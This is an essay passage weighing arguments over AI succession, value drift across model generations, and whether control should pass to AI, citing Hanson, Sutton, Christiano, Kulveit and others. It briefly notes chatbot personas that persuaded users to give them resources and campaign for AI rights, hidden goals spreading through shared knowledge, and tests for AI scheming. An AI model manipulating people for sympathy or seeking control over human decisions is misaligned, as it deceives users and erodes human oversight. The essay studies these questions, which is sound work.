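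Over many generations, exaggeration could erase a minority's values without any competition. If each model learned from its predecessor's answers and squared the odds between two opinions, a 60–40 split would become 69–31, then 84–16, then 96–4. Developers could add fresh human writing at every step, though, and Liu and colleagues tested only one step of such a chain. They trained small models on a larger model's answers to ordinary tasks, with no explicit opinion questions, and the small models still picked up its preferences.

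Whether developers could undo the damage depended on the training method. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced mixture brought even extreme models back to roughly equal agreement with both groups. A common form of preference training changed them little unless the new mixture clearly favored the other group. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, which rewards the better of several attempts, could not restore the balance with any mixture.

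Studies of other values also give mixed results. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from a model's original training lasts much better. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that compassion instilled partway through training weakened during later training, by an amount that depended on what the later training covered. In *VISA* (2026), teaching models new facts was enough to shift their values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) represents a model's values as a direction in space and measures how far training turns that direction. Training to follow instructions turned it by 83 and 89 degrees in two small Llama 3.2 models, but by less than 7 degrees in earlier Llama models.

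Models' values appear more stable without retraining. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played characters who talked with each other repeatedly, and by the strictest measure only 1.9% to 6.4% of the characters changed their values. But no character in the simulation was copied more often for having better-adapted values, and competing companies constantly retrain their models.

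Agents may also change by sharing what they learn. The AI researcher Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that a digital mind might send out copies to study different subjects and then absorb their knowledge. The knowledge could contain viruses or hidden goals that destroy a mind that absorbs it unchecked, but checking everything would make the mind learn more slowly than its rivals.

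### The argument from past generations

Hanson accepts that digital descendants will have different values and thinks people should accept it too. Caplan quoted him at Econlib as saying that our descendants will probably differ from us as much as we differ from our ancestors. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson added that parents teach their children and then leave them free to change the culture as adults. He thought denying digital minds this freedom, to keep them servile and loyal to present-day culture, looked a lot like slavery.

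Caplan did not regard emulations as his descendants, and called Hanson's view of them philosophical rather than scientific. He had also read a lot of old fiction and thought Hanson exaggerated how much people had changed.

In his second objection, Caplan identifies a real gap in the comparison, since all human cultures run on much the same brain. One of Hanson's readers imagined showing the modern world to a Stone Age hunter-gatherer, who would find most of it senseless but would recognise families, love and beauty. The same visitor would find nothing to care about in a future of spotless, empty houses tended by machines whose only goal was cleaning. Hanson replied that the values human minds can come up with are terrifying enough. That is true, but the children of cruel societies are still born with the capacity for affection, and nothing guarantees that an AI system's successors would have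 it.

The two cases also differ in speed. A hundred human generations take 2,500 to 3,000 years. Lo and Zhao estimate that each AI generation takes three months to a year, so a hundred would take 25 to 100 years. People alive at the start could then face a culture as many generations removed from their own as ours is from early Iron Age societies, with no time to influence most of the generations in between.

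Not everyone consented to past changes, either. Foragers mostly did not choose farming, and conquered peoples did not choose their conquerors' customs. History is therefore good evidence that values will change, but much weaker evidence that the people who lost theirs had no complaint. Hanson points out that farmers did not exterminate all foragers. Another reader replied that the survivors mostly lived where farmers couldn't reach them or didn't want the land.

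The charge of slavery is harder to dismiss. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also thinks it is unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and suggests regarding some of them, though not self-driving cars, as citizens. Bradley and Saad argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) that if AI systems come to deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and losing control of dangerous ones.

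But deciding what kinds of mind to create is different from ruling minds that already exist. Someone can oppose creating a billion minds with alien goals and also oppose abusing them once they exist. This distinction doesn't resolve the difficulty if developers design minds to enjoy serving. Hanson does not consider digital minds that work for subsistence wages to be slaves, as long as they may develop their own culture. A mind built never to want its own culture would fail his test.

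### The case for welcoming succession

Sutton gave Patel four reasons to think that AI or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us: no organisation decides for all of humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He also thought people should be proud of it. In his account, the universe went from dust to stars, planets and then life, and is now producing designed beings that can themselves design. Living things replicate without understanding how they work, whereas designers can understand and improve what they make. He said it was "our choice" whether to see such beings as our offspring or as strangers.

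Patel accepted the four steps but was not reassured. He said that Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. When Sutton said that he was open to change because humanity's record was poor, Patel answered that a Russian who wanted to be rid of the tsar should still have asked what the Bolsheviks planned. He suggested treating AI as good parents treat children, by teaching honesty and integrity without prescribing a career. Sutton asked whether there were universal values that everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said that this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education. Sutton then suggested that any change should be voluntary. That condition is hard to meet, because billions of people have not agreed to succession and, according to Sutton's first step, nobody can speak for them.

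A critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that few people regret the English aristocracy's loss of power in the industrial revolution, because individual aristocrats did not have to become poorer and most other people gained. If AI systems have experiences or preferences that matter, the critic argued, humans could lose their dominance in the same way, through trade and under laws that protect their property. Duvenaud had instead used the same history to warn that owners can miss most of the new wealth. The aristocrats' children could also become engineers and bankers, an escape that biological humans would lack. Another participant asked whether chimpanzees could ever have made a law that kept humans out of their forests.

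In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI should make most high-stakes decisions, but only if it meets certain conditions. There should be strong evidence that it isn't scheming. It should be much more intelligent than people, good at philosophy, consistent in its aims and willing to revise them for good reasons. It should also have proved itself on smaller decisions, such as running a company. People could keep the resources near Earth while AI used distant space to do as much good as possible.

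The argument relies on some bold guesses. The blogger guesses that a future based on a compromise among reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and that a future guided by no moral theory, which the blogger expects if humans stay in charge, would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. Continued human control would then achieve less than 1% of the possible value, and an AI with a 2% chance of finding the best future would be a better bet, provided its failures were no worse than an empty universe. But failures could be much worse if they filled space with suffering.

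Competition makes the tests hard to apply. A company under pressure will delegate to the AI that earns the most, and time spent on moral philosophy brings in no revenue. Bentham's Bulldog also warns against letting amoral profit-maximisers take most of the world's resources. Giving digital minds political rights, one of the routes the blogger proposes, would not solve the problem, because the minds that copied themselves fastest would soon have the most votes.

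### Christiano's test for a good successor

In 2018 Christiano asked when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable, thinking mainly about what it would do with the rest of the universe and less about what would happen to people on Earth. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor's future must be worth more than 90% of the future with an aligned AI.

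Very few of the systems that people might build by accident would meet this standard. Christiano guessed that unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would make up for about a quarter of the value people lost by failing to align it. He added that more thought might lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90%, so his guess left the question largely open.

Christiano distinguished between an AI that might deserve moral consideration because it can suffer and one that might want to bring about good things. A conscious AI could have terrible goals, so caring about its welfare is no reason to be happy with whatever it does. For the long-term future, its goals matter more. Optimists picture AI as our children making strange new art among the stars. He thought it just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxy and maximising something like profit.

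In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett objects that pessimists also rely on a stereotype, the paperclip-maximiser, and assume without good reason that unaligned AI would have alien or random preferences. This objection has some force, since today's models are trained on human writing and are plainly not random minds. But something shaped by humans can still have a goal that would be a poor one for a civilisation, as PepsiCo does, even though people made it, staff it and buy from it.

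Christiano thought that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and gave a deliberately strange example. Suppose people ran a simulation of evolution until it produced a civilisation much like ours, tested whether its members were decent, and gave them our world if they were. If every decent civilisation did the same, worlds would pass from one decent civilisation to another, and all of them would avoid the risk of extinction. He admitted that the scheme was hopelessly impractical, but he meant it to show that a successor could be good even if nobody had designed it to obey human wishes.

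Even so, he preferred aligned AI, because people could then think longer and still hand over control later, whereas a handover might be impossible to reverse. Some people who would mind unaligned AI less still rank it well below aligned AI. In one online exchange, a participant who opposed long delays considered unaligned AI built immediately 15% as valuable as aligned AI built immediately.

### What opponents think would be lost

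Many people who fear succession would accept minds made of silicon, but worry that what makes life good is so specific that a small omission could ruin everything else. The cleaning machines might be conscious, contented and devoted, and still leave a universe with no friendship, discovery or jokes. Bentham's Bulldog starts from a similar belief that most possible futures miss most of the value, but concludes that humans are too careless to be trusted with the search for good ones. The two sides disagree mainly about whether reflective AI would look for the things people would value on reflection, and nobody can yet test that.

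Kulveit made a different objection in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, arguing that people today have no right to make such a decision. He argued that most people want their children to inherit the future, so in practice succession would require force or trickery. He added that it would betray the earlier generations who struggled to get humanity this far, and could destroy things whose value nobody yet understands. He did not rule out a handover by a wiser future humanity. He accused advocates of defending the modest claim that some succession might be good one day, then treating it as support for any succession that competition produces.

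Most of Kulveit's essay explains why the idea spreads. Kulveit argues that people who build AI know the warnings about it but want to see themselves as heroes, and that a story in which replacing humanity is noble or inevitable eases that conflict. This may well be true of some of them, but as Kulveit acknowledges, it has no bearing on whether the idea is correct. Fear of obsolescence could equally explain why people reject the idea.

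His point about persuasion does affect how people should judge successors. Some chatbot personas have already convinced users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. Christiano warned in 2018 that developers would be able to make AI systems that seemed to deserve sympathy whether or not they did. If personas spread by winning sympathy, selection will favour those that seem to be worthy heirs, and people's feelings about them will become less reliable evidence of what they are like.

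### Why fitness and goodness can part or coincide

Hanson has another reason to welcome competition among digital minds. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he argues that the world's dominant culture faces so little competition that it is drifting into habits that will shrink it. He expects world population to fall within a few decades and innovation to pause. Groups such as the Amish would then replace the dominant culture. Amish numbers have long doubled about every 20 years, a rate that multiplies a population about a thousandfold in two centuries. Competition among digital minds could restore the pressure to be "adaptive", meaning able to last and spread.

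Nothing good can last without some fitness, since values need somebody to hold them. But a secular feminist might regard an Amish future as a serious loss even though the Amish had proved fit to survive, and might still prefer that future to a world of cleaning machines.

Price's equation applies to goodness as it does to any other trait. If every agent gets a score for goodness by some chosen standard, selection raises the average score when better agents leave more copies than the rest and lowers it when they leave fewer. Suppose half the agents in a population deal honestly and half cheat. If buyers can check the work, honest agents might leave 10% more copies per generation than cheats, and after 20 generations they would make up 87% of the population. If buyers can't check and cheats have the same advantage, honest agents would fall to 13%.

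Another reader asked Hanson why anyone should want a culture so adaptive that its members lived at subsistence, when people might live better in a slightly less competitive one. Hanson answered that we don't know how to stay "just a bit maladaptive", and that without selection we will drift further and further into maladaptation. He may be right that no society has learned to do this deliberately. But the honest agents could survive without weaker competition as long as buyers could check their work.
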